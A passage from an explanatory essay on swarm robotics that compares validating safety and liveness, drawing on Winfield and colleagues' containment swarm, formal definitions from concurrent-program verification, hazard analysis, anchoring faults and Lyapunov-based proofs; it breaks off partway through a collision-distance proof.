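# Why validating safety is harder than validating liveness in swarm intelligence systems

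## The claim and the two properties it compares

Swarm intelligence is purposeful collective behaviour that arises from many simple agents acting on local information, with no central controller. Social insects are the best-known natural example. Engineers have applied the idea to groups of robots that each sense and communicate only over a short range. Proposed uses include marine robots that find and contain oil spills, and search robots that enter a collapsed building to look for survivors while mapping its cavities. A robot swarm has no leader whose loss would stop it, and it often keeps working when some of its members break down. The drawback for designers is that the group's behaviour is emergent, meaning it results from the robots' interactions with one another and their surroundings and is not written in any robot's program.

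This makes it hard to show in advance what a swarm will do. An engineer who wants to deploy one needs evidence of two properties: liveness, meaning that it will do its job, and safety, meaning that it will do no harm. *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* (Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, 2005) reported that promising models existed for liveness, but that for safety "no tools exist". How far that finding holds depends on what the two words mean, and computer scientists had by then used them in a narrower sense for nearly thirty years.

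### A swarm that surrounds an object

The three authors based their argument on a swarm from their own laboratory in Bristol, in which mobile robots find an object and form a ring around it. The object might represent a chemical hazard. Their 2006 follow-up, *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, describes the mechanism most clearly and shows 30 simulated robots at work on a flat surface.

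Each robot has a limited-range radio. As it moves, it periodically broadcasts an "I am here" message containing its own identity and those of its current neighbours. Robots within range receive the message but do not relay it. When robot A stops receiving messages from robot R, it uses the neighbour lists it has received to count how many of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with R. If that number is at or below a threshold called beta, A treats this as a sign that it is leaving the swarm and turns 180 degrees. With beta at 2, for example, A carries on only if at least three of those neighbours are still in contact with R. Once its number of connections rises again, A picks a new direction at random.

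This rule alone keeps the group together, even in unbounded space, and no robot needs to know where it or any other robot is. The swarm is defined as coherent if any break in its overall connectivity lasts less than a set time, C.

The robots need one more rule to surround the object. Beta is normally low, typically 2 or 3, but a robot that senses the object sets its beta to infinity, so that losing any connection makes it turn back. Robots that sense the object therefore move differently from those that don't, and this difference draws the whole group towards it. The robots use short-range sensors to avoid hitting the object or one another, and they form a ring around it, although the program contains no instruction to form one.

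A robot can have only a limited number of neighbours at once, and that limit does not grow with the swarm, so the algorithm scales linearly with the number of robots. Winfield and colleagues tested it extensively in simulation and less extensively on a small fleet of laboratory robots. They described the fleet as an "embodied" simulation to check that the algorithm still works with noisy sensors and motors, not as a real application.

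### The verdict of 2005

Winfield and colleagues defined liveness as exhibiting desirable behaviours and safety as not exhibiting undesirable ones. For liveness, they proposed mathematical models of the swarm, chiefly rate equations, which describe how the average number of robots in each state changes. For safety, they proposed hazard analysis, in which engineers try to list everything that might go wrong. They also had a way to design single robots whose motion is provably stable, using Lyapunov methods (which rely on a quantity that decreases along every motion), and they conjectured that this approach might extend to the whole swarm.

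The follow-up paper recalls its authors' earlier argument that systems which employ emergence should in principle be no harder to validate than other complex systems. The problem they found was a lack of tools. The abstract of the 2005 paper says that some of the tools for a dependable swarm exist and "many do not". The follow-up, a year or so later, restates this with "most" instead of "many".

The follow-up also describes proving safety as probably the most challenging task in assuring dependability, because one must first "identify and articulate all possible undesirable behaviours". It adds that an undesirable behaviour need not be unsafe in the ordinary sense. For example, a containment swarm that surrounds the wrong object may hurt nobody, but its behaviour is still undesirable. Safety in the 2005 verdict therefore covers every kind of misbehaviour, harmful or merely unwanted, foreseen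 or not.

### Something bad never happens, something good eventually does

The older usage comes from the study of concurrent programs, in which several processes run at the same time and may interleave in a vast number of ways. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties of such programs, meaning that something will not happen, from liveness properties, meaning that something must happen.

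Lamport's first example has a producer that puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* messages, and a consumer that takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds a message to a full buffer and the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer, so the proof must show that the number *n* of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*. To prove this without reasoning about long histories, Lamport wrote down a condition that implies the bound and checked that it is an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and no single step by either process can make it false.

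Showing that each step preserves a condition does not prove a liveness property, because a program can preserve every good condition and still never reach its goal. The usual proof, called a well-foundedness argument, finds a quantity that must keep falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of items left on a list. The containment swarm has no obvious quantity of this kind. The number of robots missing from the ring may not keep falling, because robots choose random headings after each return to the group, and one that has joined the ring may well leave it again.

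*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave exact definitions of safety and liveness, which Lamport had described informally. It represents a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, s₀ s₁ s₂ …, and if the system stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set.

- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite opening piece that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
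- *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole run in *P*.

Two runs of the containment swarm show the difference. The property is that no break in connectivity lasts as long as C, which here is ten seconds. In one run, the swarm stays connected for 40 seconds, splits into two groups, and is still split at second 50. The property fails at that moment, and the run still violates it even if the groups merge at second 51 and stay together for a year. Alpern and Schneider call such a bad event irremediable.

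For the second run, take the property that the ring eventually closes. If the ring still has a gap after an hour, a day or a month, the property hasn't been refuted, because the ring might close in the next minute. One would have to see the entire infinite run to know that the property fails. Alpern and Schneider attached Cicero's line "While there's life there's hope" to their definition of liveness.

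This difference, known as finite refutation, is useful in practice. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, points out that a run that violates a safety property has a shortest violating piece, so one can usually identify the step that caused the violation. A log file that ends in a collision is therefore enough to disprove "the robots never collide", and the engineer can also use it to see where to look for the fault.

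Confirmation works the other way round. If the ring closes during a test, liveness is confirmed for that run, but a test without a collision doesn't rule out a collision a minute later. An engineer who relies on trials will therefore collect confirmations of liveness but, for safety, only runs in which no violation has occurred yet. This may explain some of the imbalance that Winfield and colleagues felt, though success in one run is still little evidence about untested runs.

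Winfield and colleagues noted that robots often cannot tell when their task is complete. Robots that have gathered scattered objects into a cluster may, if left running, pull it apart and rebuild it somewhere else. In that case, "the objects are eventually in a cluster" is true and "they are in a cluster again and again" may be true, but "they eventually stay in a cluster" is false. All three are liveness properties, and a customer probably wants the last.

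### Fairness

Lamport's model of a program allows runs in which the same process executes at every step. He noted in 1977 that such runs don't invalidate a proof of safety, but that a proof of liveness has to exclude them. The assumption that excludes them is fairness, which *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Owicki and Lamport, 1982) describes as the guarantee that every process gets a chance to make progress, whatever the others do.

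It follows from the definitions that fairness assumptions don't affect whether a safety property holds. Suppose an unfair run leads to a collision. The collision happens after finitely many steps, and the run can then continue fairly, with every robot getting its turns. The result is a fair run with the same collision. So if no fair run contains a collision, no unfair run does either. This argument fails for liveness, because the unfairness itself may prevent the good event from ever happening.

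Owicki and Lamport observed that a system is automatically fair if each process runs on its own processor, and every robot has its own processor. But the containment swarm also depends on its radio link, and they suggest treating a communication medium as another process, which may lose or alter messages. A liveness proof for the swarm would therefore also have to assume that the link delivers messages intact often enough.

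A proof can assume either weak or strong fairness. Under weak fairness, an action that stays possible without interruption must eventually occur. Under strong fairness, an action that becomes possible again and again must eventually occur, even if it keeps becoming impossible in between. For example, if a robot at the edge of radio range keeps drifting in and out of contact, strong fairness guarantees that it eventually receives a message, but weak fairness does not, because contact never lasts. Whether radios in a real arena behave that well has to be measured, because the proof only assumes it.

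### Every requirement on a run splits in two

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The swarm stays connected until it has closed the ring" forbids losing connection before the ring closes, which is a safety property, and requires the ring to close eventually, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

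To prove this, let *S* be the smallest safety property that contains a given property *P*. *S* consists of every run whose finite prefixes can all be continued in some way that satisfies *P*. Let *L* contain every run except those in *S* but not in *P*. Any run in both *S* and *L* must be in *P*, and every run in *P* is in both, so *P* is exactly the intersection of *S* and *L*.

The remaining step is to show that *L* is a liveness property, meaning that every finite sequence of states has a continuation in *L*. If the sequence begins some run in *P*, that run is also in *L*, because *L* contains *P*. If it begins no run in *P*, every continuation falls outside *S* and is therefore in *L*, because *L* contains everything outside *S*.

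For the swarm claim, this means that requirements about single runs involve no third kind of property besides safety and liveness. But the theorem does not cover many requirements in swarm engineering, because they concern collections of runs, such as "The ring closes in 95 per cent of trials". Winfield and colleagues remark that a statistical measure of this kind often defines task completion in swarm robotics.

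The theorem also does not prove that the split into safety and liveness is the natural one. In the same paper, Alpern and Schneider show that if a system has more than one state, every property is also the conjunction of two liveness properties. The case for separating safety from liveness rests more on their different proof methods, since safety is proved with an invariant and liveness with a quantity that decreases.

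### Deadlines change the label

A containment swarm needs to surround a spill within a time limit, not just eventually. Lamport made the same point about programs in 1977, when he wrote that in practice one wants to prove that something will happen within some reasonable time. Adding a deadline formally turns the liveness property into a safety property. "The ring closes within ten minutes" fails at an identifiable moment, when ten minutes have passed and the ring still has a gap, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the failure.

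The version with the deadline is usually harder to prove because the prover has to account for how long each step can take. To prove it, Lamport had to assume, in effect, a bound on how much faster one process can run than another. He illustrated the difference between "eventually" and "by a deadline" with a small program that counts down to zero from some positive whole number. The program provably halts, but no single time limit covers every starting number.

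Deadlock is a state in which no process can make further progress. Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties, because a deadlock is a definite event that occurs at a definite time. This may also surprise an engineer, since robots that jam in a corridor have failed to do their job, which sounds like a failure of liveness. Even coherence, the containment swarm's most basic purpose, is formally a safety property, because it forbids breaks of length C.

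The table sorts some requirements on the containment swarm under both vocabularies.

| Requirement | Formal sense | Engineering sense |
|---|---|---|
| No two robots ever collide | safety | safety |
| No break in connectivity lasts as long as C | safety | liveness |
| The ring closes within ten minutes | safety | liveness |
| The ring eventually closes | liveness | liveness |
| A robot that blocks a doorway eventually moves away | liveness | safety |
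| The swarm shows no undesirable behaviour at all | no definite property until someone lists the behaviours | safety |

The last row is the most important. A formal safety property concerns one stated bad event, but under Alpern and Schneider's definition, several safety properties combined are also a safety property. If there were a complete list of the bad events a swarm might produce, engineering safety would largely become one long formal safety property, apart from items like the blocked doorway. No such list exists for a swarm, and the formal definitions don't help in writing one because they assume the bad events have already been identified.

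### In ordinary verification, liveness is the harder one

Most people who verify programs would have expected liveness to be harder to validate than safety, the opposite of the 2005 verdict. In *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982), Owicki and Lamport wrote that several methods existed for proving safety properties of concurrent programs, but that formal proof of liveness had "received little attention". They judged Lamport's 1977 liveness proofs, even for simple properties, to be "unbearably long and hard to follow". In a note on the 1982 paper, Lamport says that his earlier method never seemed practical.

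Decades of better tools have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Bondarev, Ziborov and Yanovich, 2026) reviews more than 20 verified consensus protocols, which computers in a network use to agree on a shared record. It reports that liveness proofs are substantially less common than safety proofs and "significantly harder to mechanize". This is because a liveness proof depends on assumptions about timeouts, message delivery, scheduling and sometimes random choices, whereas safety depends much more on the logic of the protocol itself. For Raft, a widely studied protocol, the review describes a machine-checked proof of safety but no accompanying proof of liveness.

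Some of the difficulty of proving liveness is a matter of principle. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in a fully asynchronous network in which a computer may fail, so any proof that a protocol will reach consensus there must assume more about the network or rely on randomness. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) adds that for some families of systems, an algorithm can always decide whether a safety property holds at every system size, but no algorithm can do so for liveness. The same paper warns that checking safety alone may certify an algorithm that never does anything, so a collision check alone could approve a swarm whose robots never move.

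Like swarms, consensus protocols consist of many similar participants that exchange messages, and some participants may fail or cheat. The reversal therefore needs an explanation, and the most plausible one is that researchers in the two fields are measuring different things. The designer of a consensus protocol knows before starting that the main event to prevent is two honest participants committing to conflicting records. Almost everything that Bondarev and colleagues count as safety is some version of this requirement. Winfield and colleagues had no such requirement to start from and were asking about all the wrong things a swarm might do.

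Consensus researchers seem to meet the same trouble when they look beyond the classical pair of properties. Bondarev and colleagues describe a growing set of further requirements, including that participants cannot exploit early sight of other people's transactions and that a coalition cannot bias the outcome. Researchers added these requirements as they found new ways for a protocol to go wrong, and they had to write each one down before anyone could prove that a protocol met it.

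"Safety is harder to validate than liveness" is therefore incomplete unless it names a safety property, such as avoiding collisions between robots, meeting a deadline, keeping the swarm from splitting, or avoiding everything undesirable. It must also specify a method, because the ranking can change with the method. Proof favours safety, since a safety proof can often proceed one step at a time without assuming fairness. In a trial, liveness has the advantage, because a trial can show that the swarm did its job but not that nothing bad would have happened a minute later. The evidence on swarms has to show which safety property is harder to establish than liveness, and by which method.

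## Listing what a swarm must not do

Winfield and colleagues made hazard analysis the first step in showing that a swarm is safe. Any proof that follows covers only the hazards listed in that analysis.

### Why no formal method writes the list

A formal method determines whether a model of a system has a stated property. Engineers supply both the model and the property. The mathematics cannot identify a behaviour as undesirable, because that depends on who is nearby and what they need. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) gives the example of warehouse robots that block exit routes. A robot parked in front of an exit is doing the same thing as one parked in front of a shelf, and it is a hazard only because people may have to leave the building. A search through all the model's states can find a blocked exit only if the model contains exits, which means someone must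 already have thought to include them.

Emergence makes the list harder to write. With a conventional machine, an engineer can go through a limited number of parts and ask how each might fail. In a swarm, a hazard that exists only in the collective may arise without a fault in any robot. For example, warehouse robots programmed to stop when the robot ahead stops could form a queue that blocks the exit, although each robot would pass an inspection.

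Winfield and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They attributed undesirable behaviour in a reasonably well understood environment to either random hardware faults or systematic errors, meaning design mistakes. In a single robot, a design mistake is in the hardware or the program. Because no separate program defines the swarm's overall behaviour, they concluded that a systematic error at the level of the swarm can only be an error in its specification. On this view, the blocked exit results from an omission in the specification.

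They wanted specifications without contradictions or omissions, particularly about the environment. They looked to temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events unfold over time, which Winfield and others had already applied to the containment swarm. Logic can expose a contradiction because both of the clashing requirements are written down, but it is much less useful for finding something the specification leaves out.

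Older industries fill such gaps partly from their accident records, but swarm engineers had almost none. In 2006, Winfield and colleagues knew of no real-world application of a robot swarm. In *From robot swarms to ethical robots* (2015), Winfield could name only one, a group of autonomous parachutes that stay close together while delivering supplies.

### Six robot faults and five swarm behaviours

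Hazard analysis can still reveal things nobody expected. Winfield and colleagues applied a standard form of it, failure mode and effects analysis, to their containment swarm. Engineers using this method trace how each possible failure of a part would affect the whole system. The swarm has no shared components, so they reasoned that its only internal hazards are faults in individual robots. The robots are identical, so one list of faults covers them all.

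They listed six faults and considered how each would affect five swarm behaviours if it occurred in one robot or a few. A dash in the table means no effect.

| Swarm behaviour | Motors fail | Radio fails | Avoidance sensors fail | Object sensor fails | Control system fails | Everything fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying together | – | lost robots | – | – | lost robots | – |
| Keeping the radio network connected | – | lost robots | – | – | lost robots | – |
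| Moving towards the object | anchoring | lost robots | – | – | anchoring | – |
| Avoiding obstacles | anchoring | lost robots | collisions | – | anchoring | – |
| Surrounding the object | anchoring | lost robots | collisions | – | anchoring | – |

Of the 30 combinations, 15 have no effect. Nine have an effect that Winfield and colleagues rated as minor, either robots loose in the environment or collisions with obstacles or the object. The remaining six have the one effect they rated as serious, which they called anchoring.

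Anchoring happens when a robot's motors fail but its radio keeps working. The robot goes on broadcasting its "I am here" message, so its neighbours still count it as a member of the swarm. When they move towards the object, they begin to lose contact with the failed robot, and their program turns them round. One stationary robot can therefore hold back the healthy ones. If its power supply had failed too, it would have dropped out of the network and the others would have steered round it as an obstacle. Total power loss is the worst fault for the robot but the least harmful to the swarm, so an engineer who ranked faults by damage to the robot would put them in the wrong order.

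The analysis was qualitative, covered only internal hazards, and assumed that a robot's subsystems fail independently. The table's layout is a more basic limitation. Each column is a fault and each row is a behaviour the designers wanted, so most of the table shows whether a fault stops the swarm from doing its job, which is closer to liveness than to safety. The warehouse queue doesn't fit in any row or column, because nobody intended it and none of its robots is faulty. The engineers filled in all 30 cells, but that doesn't show they chose the right rows and columns.

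### A formula with a best swarm size

Winfield and colleagues then asked how anchoring affects the reliability of swarms of different sizes. They simplified the table to three states. Each robot has dead motors and a working radio with probability *p*₁, has failed completely with probability *p*₆, and otherwise works. Their reliability formula assumes that robots fail independently, and that a swarm of *N* robots works if it contains no anchor and at least one working robot.

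The probability that none of the *N* robots is an anchor is (1 − *p*₁)^*N*. This includes the case in which every robot has failed completely, which has probability *p*₆^*N* and in which the swarm obviously doesn't work. Subtracting that case gives the reliability:

R = (1 − *p*₁)^*N* − *p*₆^*N*

As the swarm grows, the subtracted term soon becomes negligible, because it is very unlikely that every robot is dead. But the other term also falls, because each extra robot is another possible anchor. To find the best size, one sets the derivative of R with respect to *N* to zero and solves:

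*N* = ln[ln *p*₆ / ln(1 − *p*₁)] / ln[(1 − *p*₁) / *p*₆]

Winfield and colleagues took *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₆ = 0.1 as an example, which makes complete failure a hundred times as likely as anchoring. The best swarm size is then about 3.4 robots. R is 0.899 for a single robot and 0.996 for three or four, then drops to 0.990 for ten, 0.970 for thirty and about 0.905 for a hundred. Even with anchoring this rare, redundancy adds almost no further benefit after the fourth robot.

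The exact optimum is not very reliable. The formula counts a swarm with one working robot as a success, although Winfield and colleagues had just rejected a simpler formula because emergent behaviour needs several robots. It also assumes that a single anchor makes the swarm fail, whereas their analysis describes anchoring as hindering or preventing movement. They used the result mainly to argue that designers should make motor failure less likely or less harmful, and they still held that swarms get an unusual degree of fault tolerance "for free".

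### Fault tolerance in larger swarms

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) tested that belief on hardware. Ten e-pucks, which are small laboratory robots, had to travel as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow, and this difference moved the group towards the beacon. The effect needs at least five robots, so a lone e-puck could not do the task.

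The experimenters made one or two robots fail, either completely or only in the motors, and ran each case ten times. They measured the time from the failure until the last moving robot escaped the failed robot's influence, which they called the self-repair time.

| Failure | Mean self-repair time |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 s |
| One robot fails completely | 387 s |
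| Two robots fail completely | 453 s |
| One robot loses its motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots lose their motors only | 1,279 s, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

The hardware results agree with the 2006 ranking. Complete failures delayed the swarm only slightly, while a single anchor more than doubled the self-repair time, although that time varied widely between runs (standard deviation 417 seconds). The swarm always escaped from one anchor, so the 2006 formula seems to overstate the danger by treating one as fatal. With two anchors, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs.

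To estimate what happens in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield combined three relationships. The swarm's speed is proportional to 1/√*N*, its diameter is proportional to √*N*, and it has to travel half its diameter on average to leave a failed robot behind. Dividing that distance by the speed gives a self-repair time proportional to *N*. The time measured with ten robots was 879 seconds, which gives an estimate of 87.9 seconds for each robot in the swarm. Bjerknes and Winfield also assumed that the swarm can recover as long as no more than 10 per cent of its robots have failed, and that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, a figure from an earlier study of 13 robots over two years.

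With ten robots, self-repair takes about 15 minutes. Each robot has roughly a 3 per cent chance of failing in that time, so another failure is unlikely before the swarm has recovered. With 40 robots, self-repair takes nearly an hour, and each robot's chance of failing rises to about 11.5 per cent. The expected number of failures is then 4.6, more than the four the swarm can tolerate, and its reliability in the model is about 0.5. If robots lasted 24 hours on average, the swarm could grow to 70 robots, rather than 20, before its reliability fell below 0.9.

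These numbers are rough. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the 10 per cent limit comes from trials with ten robots and may not hold for more. The model also treats every breakdown as the worst kind, which is probably too pessimistic. The trend seems much more reliable than the figures, because a larger swarm has more failures and takes longer to recover from each one. An engineer therefore can't reuse a small swarm's list of hazards unchanged for a large one, since several anchors at once would be unlikely among ten robots but expected among a hundred.

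Both the 2006 paper and the later study propose a kind of immune system, in which robots detect a failing neighbour and isolate it. This new behaviour would have its own hazards, such as isolating a healthy neighbour by mistake. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) notes that many faults develop gradually, and tests a scheme that deals with them before they hinder the swarm. In almost all cases tested, this worked at least as well as reacting to faults after they occurred. Gradual faults are also hard to record in a failure table, because its columns normally treat a part as either working or broken.

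### Deciding when the job is done

Liveness also needs a specification, which swarm engineers find hard to write. Winfield and colleagues called task completion "hard to pin down", since success is often statistical and the robots may lack the sensors, the computing power or a wide enough view to recognise it. Designers also often don't know how many robots a given emergent behaviour needs.

The beacon trials show how much can depend on the definition. In the six runs in which the swarm reached the beacon despite two anchors, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones, so as few as five of the original ten arrived. Bjerknes and Winfield counted these runs as arrivals, but a customer who needed eight robots at the beacon would not count them that way.

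A customer can settle this kind of question by making a decision, though. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama and Wilson, 2023), a process for assuring the safety of swarms, includes sample requirements under which a robot has delivered a box only when all four of the box's feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. The requirement could have been three feet, but it was clear that delivery needed a definition. Designers can make a vaguely described task more precise, but they can't do the same for a hazard they haven't identified. People who watch the swarm at work will also tend to notice a poor definition of success fairly soon, whereas they may not notice a missing hazard until it causes harm.

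The difference may also affect where researchers put their effort. *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing*, which uses a swarm of drones as its example, reports several studies on achieving desirable emergent behaviour but little attention to the risk of undesirable emergence. *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* (O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds, 2019) describes a swarm's specification as covering its task and its coherence, both of which the designers want it to achieve.

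### What engineers write down today

Hunt and Hauert proposed their checklist because they found little systematic assessment of swarm safety. It has ten questions for engineers to answer before deployment. Four concern ethics, the law, ways to analyse failures afterwards, and whether users can intervene. The other six cover physical harm, behavioural harm and security, each with one question about the individual robot and one about the swarm. The questions about the swarm are the main improvement over a fault table, because engineers have to consider the swarm as a whole even if every robot works correctly.

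The two researchers tried the checklist on an imaginary swarm of 100 "bubblebots", small floating robots that measure pollution in an enclosed harbour and display their readings as coloured lights. When they asked about single robots, they considered whether a seabird might swallow one. When they asked about the swarm, they saw that 100 robots could distract animals from their usual feeding, or gather in one spot and damage boats, even if every robot worked correctly.

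Engineers end up with a written answer to each of the ten questions. Hunt and Hauert say their example is not "an exhaustive assessment". They made the questions overlap on purpose, so that engineers consider the same danger from several angles. This probably catches more hazards, but it gives no estimate of how many all ten questions miss.

Engineers who follow AERoS write down much more. The process has six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, and produces a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. Abeywickrama and Wilson developed it because the existing ISO robot standards deal with individual robots and don't cover properties that emerge in a swarm. Their example is a swarm that stores and returns coats in a public cloakroom, where one hazard is that robots block critical paths.

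They derived numbered requirements from such hazards. Robots must move at less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of an attendee. The swarm may have at most one high-impact collision in a day without faults, and at most 10 per cent of its robots may stand still outside the delivery site at any time. Other requirements set limits for a swarm in which half the robots have faulty wheel motors, so the specification now covers the kind of partial failure that causes anchoring. Several requirements allow a few bad events instead of forbidding them, which makes the requirements easier to meet but means that checking them takes many runs.

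One requirement is that every robot outside the delivery site must move at least once every 100 seconds. For a robot blocking a doorway, this deadline turns a formal liveness property into a formal safety property that a monitor can check. The requirement doesn't fully cover the hazard, because a crowd of robots could keep moving within the doorway, satisfy both this requirement and the limit on stationary robots, and still leave no room for anyone to get out.

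AERoS has no measure of completeness for hazards. It lists completeness among its requirements, but applies the term to test data, meaning the number and variety of trials. The system safety assessment identifies the hazards, and its results are an input to the AERoS process. The diagram of how hazards arise begins with failures of individual robots, so the healthy queue again has no obvious place in it. AERoS validated its requirements through a review by one safety engineering expert, then through tests of all but one requirement in a simulated copy of a laboratory arena 4 metres square. Simulation can show whether a threshold is realistic, but the expert's review was the main opportunity to notice a missing requirement.

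Engineers also log the differences they expect between the tests and real use. This is a sensible precaution, but the log again omits any difference they don't anticipate. *AERoS* leaves a worked example of the entire process to future work.

### Interactions and permits

Some safety engineers prefer Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from a system's control structure rather than from broken parts. They draw the system as controllers, controlled processes and feedback loops, then look for control actions that would be unsafe. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA can find unsafe interactions between components that are all working correctly. STPA therefore seems right for the warehouse queue.

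Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied an extended version to Valkyrie, a Norwegian military drone system. They argue that failure mode analysis does not adequately address emergent behaviour or coordination failures. Their analysts examined nine elements of coordination, such as authority, communication and predictability, using records from a five-day operator course. They found that operators sometimes mistook a command for a colleague's suggestion, that alerts overwhelmed them, and that they were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise.

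These interaction hazards arise mainly between people and drones. Each operator managed at most three drones, and the course certified the operators rather than the swarm's behaviour. Stensrud and colleagues say their approach provided a level of "analytical completeness" that ad hoc methods could not. They considered all nine elements but do not estimate the hazards outside them.

STPA's suitability for swarms is also disputed. In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, part of the University of York's safety guidance, Baumgart and Punnekkat consider it suited to static, monolithic systems and unable to deal with emergent behaviour when many machines work together. This is probably because the analysis starts from a diagram of who controls what, and in a swarm that diagram changes whenever a robot moves into or out of radio range.

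Regulators mostly leave operators to list what a swarm must not do. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Japan creates new guidelines for the simultaneous operation of multiple UAS*, Japan's guidelines for flying several drones at once require operators to check the risks of their own use against examples such as fatigue, close contact, lost communications and malfunctions. Operators must also plan how to prevent each incident and how to recover from it. NEDO's *Example filled Version Checklist Category II Flight v.1.0* (2025), which supports permit applications, lists items that operators must show they comply with, but submitting it does not guarantee approval. These documents concern people who supervise several drones, so they don't directly address emergent behaviour.

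The European Union has no specific rules for drone swarms, according to *Regulatory-Compliant Integration of Drone Swarms* in the trade magazine Drones. Operators justify each type of operation under SORA 2.5, a general drone risk assessment with 24 safety objectives. It sets no numerical limit on the probability of a collision, and working through its objectives does not show how many swarm-level hazards an applicant has overlooked.

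For higher-risk missions, operators must show that the consequences of losing control would stay within an approved volume of air and the ground area assigned to it. This requirement, known as containment, does not depend on listing everything the swarm might do inside the volume. Leaving the volume is a single specified event, and preventing it protects people outside from many misbehaviours that nobody has listed. The approach works best when nobody is inside the volume. In a warehouse or a cloakroom, people share the space with the robots, so engineers still have to identify hazards such as a blocked exit.

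## Proofs of convergence and of collision avoidance for moving robots

A collision between two robots is easy to specify, and control engineers have studied it for decades. They model each robot as a point that moves continuously under known equations, then look for a function of the robots' positions that proves the property they want. A Lyapunov function, which decreases along every motion, proves that the robots settle at their goal. If a barrier function stays above zero, the robots never enter an unsafe state. For collisions, the barrier proof is usually easier to find and scales much better as robots are added. But robots that avoid collisions by slowing down may never finish their job.

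### From a falling quantity to arrival

Suppose a robot is *x* metres from its goal and drives towards it at speed *kx*, so it slows down as it gets closer. Let *V* = *x*². *V* is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. It changes at the rate −2*kx*², which is negative everywhere except at the goal.

The proof of convergence is by contradiction. *V* keeps falling but can't go below zero, so it must approach some limit *L*. If *L* were positive, *V* would always be at least *L*, and so would always fall at a rate of at least 2*kL*. It would then drop below *L* in a finite time, which contradicts *L* being the limit. So *L* is zero, and the robot converges to its goal.

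Unlike the counts in Lamport's liveness proofs, a distance can keep falling without ever reaching zero. For example, 1 + 1/*t* falls as *t* grows but stays above 1. A Lyapunov proof therefore has to show that *V* doesn't level off above zero, usually by confining the robot to a bounded region where *V*'s rate of decrease can't approach zero before *V* does.

*V* also gives a safety property. Because *V* never rises, a robot that starts 3 metres from its goal never gets further away than that, so it can't reach any hazard outside the 3-metre circle around the goal. In this simple case there is also a deadline, because with *k* = 1 per second the robot is within a centimetre of its goal after 5.7 seconds.

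### Designing one robot's controller around *V*

Real robots have momentum. A motor sets a force, not a velocity, so a robot already moving away from its goal will be further away a moment later whatever its controller does. *V* then rises for a while, and the basic theorem no longer applies.

Harper and Winfield, in *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control*, extended the theorem to cover this case. Their version allows *V* to rise at first if the rise slows quickly enough. If *V* starts at *V*₀, rises no faster than *r* and decelerates by at least *a*, its peak is at most *V*₀ + *r*²/(2*a*). The second term is the formula for the stopping distance of a braking car. For example, with *V*₀ = 4, *r* = 2 and *a* = 4, *V* never exceeds 4.5.

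Engineers normally start with a controller and search for a Lyapunov function for it. Harper and Winfield reversed the order in a procedure they call Direct Lyapunov Design. The designer models the robot's dynamics, chooses a goal, and lays a grid of points over the states around it. At each grid point, the designer selects the command that makes *V* decelerate most. A lookup table of these commands becomes the robot's controller. The designer can then use the formula for the peak to calculate how close to the goal the robot must start to stay within the region the grid covers.

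Harper and Winfield equate liveness with this kind of convergence on a goal. They acknowledge that their procedure doesn't strictly prove stability, because it checks the condition at a finite number of points, but they expect stability to hold between the points if the robot's motion varies smoothly. The procedure proves nothing about safety, because none of its steps involves a hazard. They tested it on a simulated aircraft controller, again only for liveness.

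For safety, they proposed making the robot's motion unstable at the hazard, so that the robot always moves away from it. They were still working on the theorem needed to extend this to robots with momentum. A more basic difficulty is that instability concerns motions that begin near the hazard, but an engineer also needs a guarantee about robots that approach it from further away. For example, a pendulum's upright position is unstable, yet a pendulum pushed hard enough swings straight through it.

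### One function for the goal and the hazard

In 2005, Winfield and colleagues suggested a more direct way to combine the two properties. They took *V* to be the robot's distance to the goal divided by its distance to the hazard. *V* is zero at the goal and grows without limit as the robot approaches the hazard. They conjectured that if *V* always decreases, the robot is both live and safe.

For a hazard at a single point, the safety half is correct and takes only a few lines to prove. Let the goal and the hazard be a distance *D* apart, and let *V* start at *c*. Since *V* never rises, the robot's distance to the goal is always at most *c* times its distance to the hazard, *b*. The straight line from goal to hazard is no longer than a route through the robot, so *D* ≤ *cb* + *b*. Therefore:

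*b* ≥ *D*/(*c* + 1)

If *D* = 10 metres and the robot starts 2 metres from the hazard, on the side away from the goal, it is 12 metres from the goal. Then *c* = 6, and the robot can never come closer to the hazard than 10/7 metres, or about 1.43 metres.

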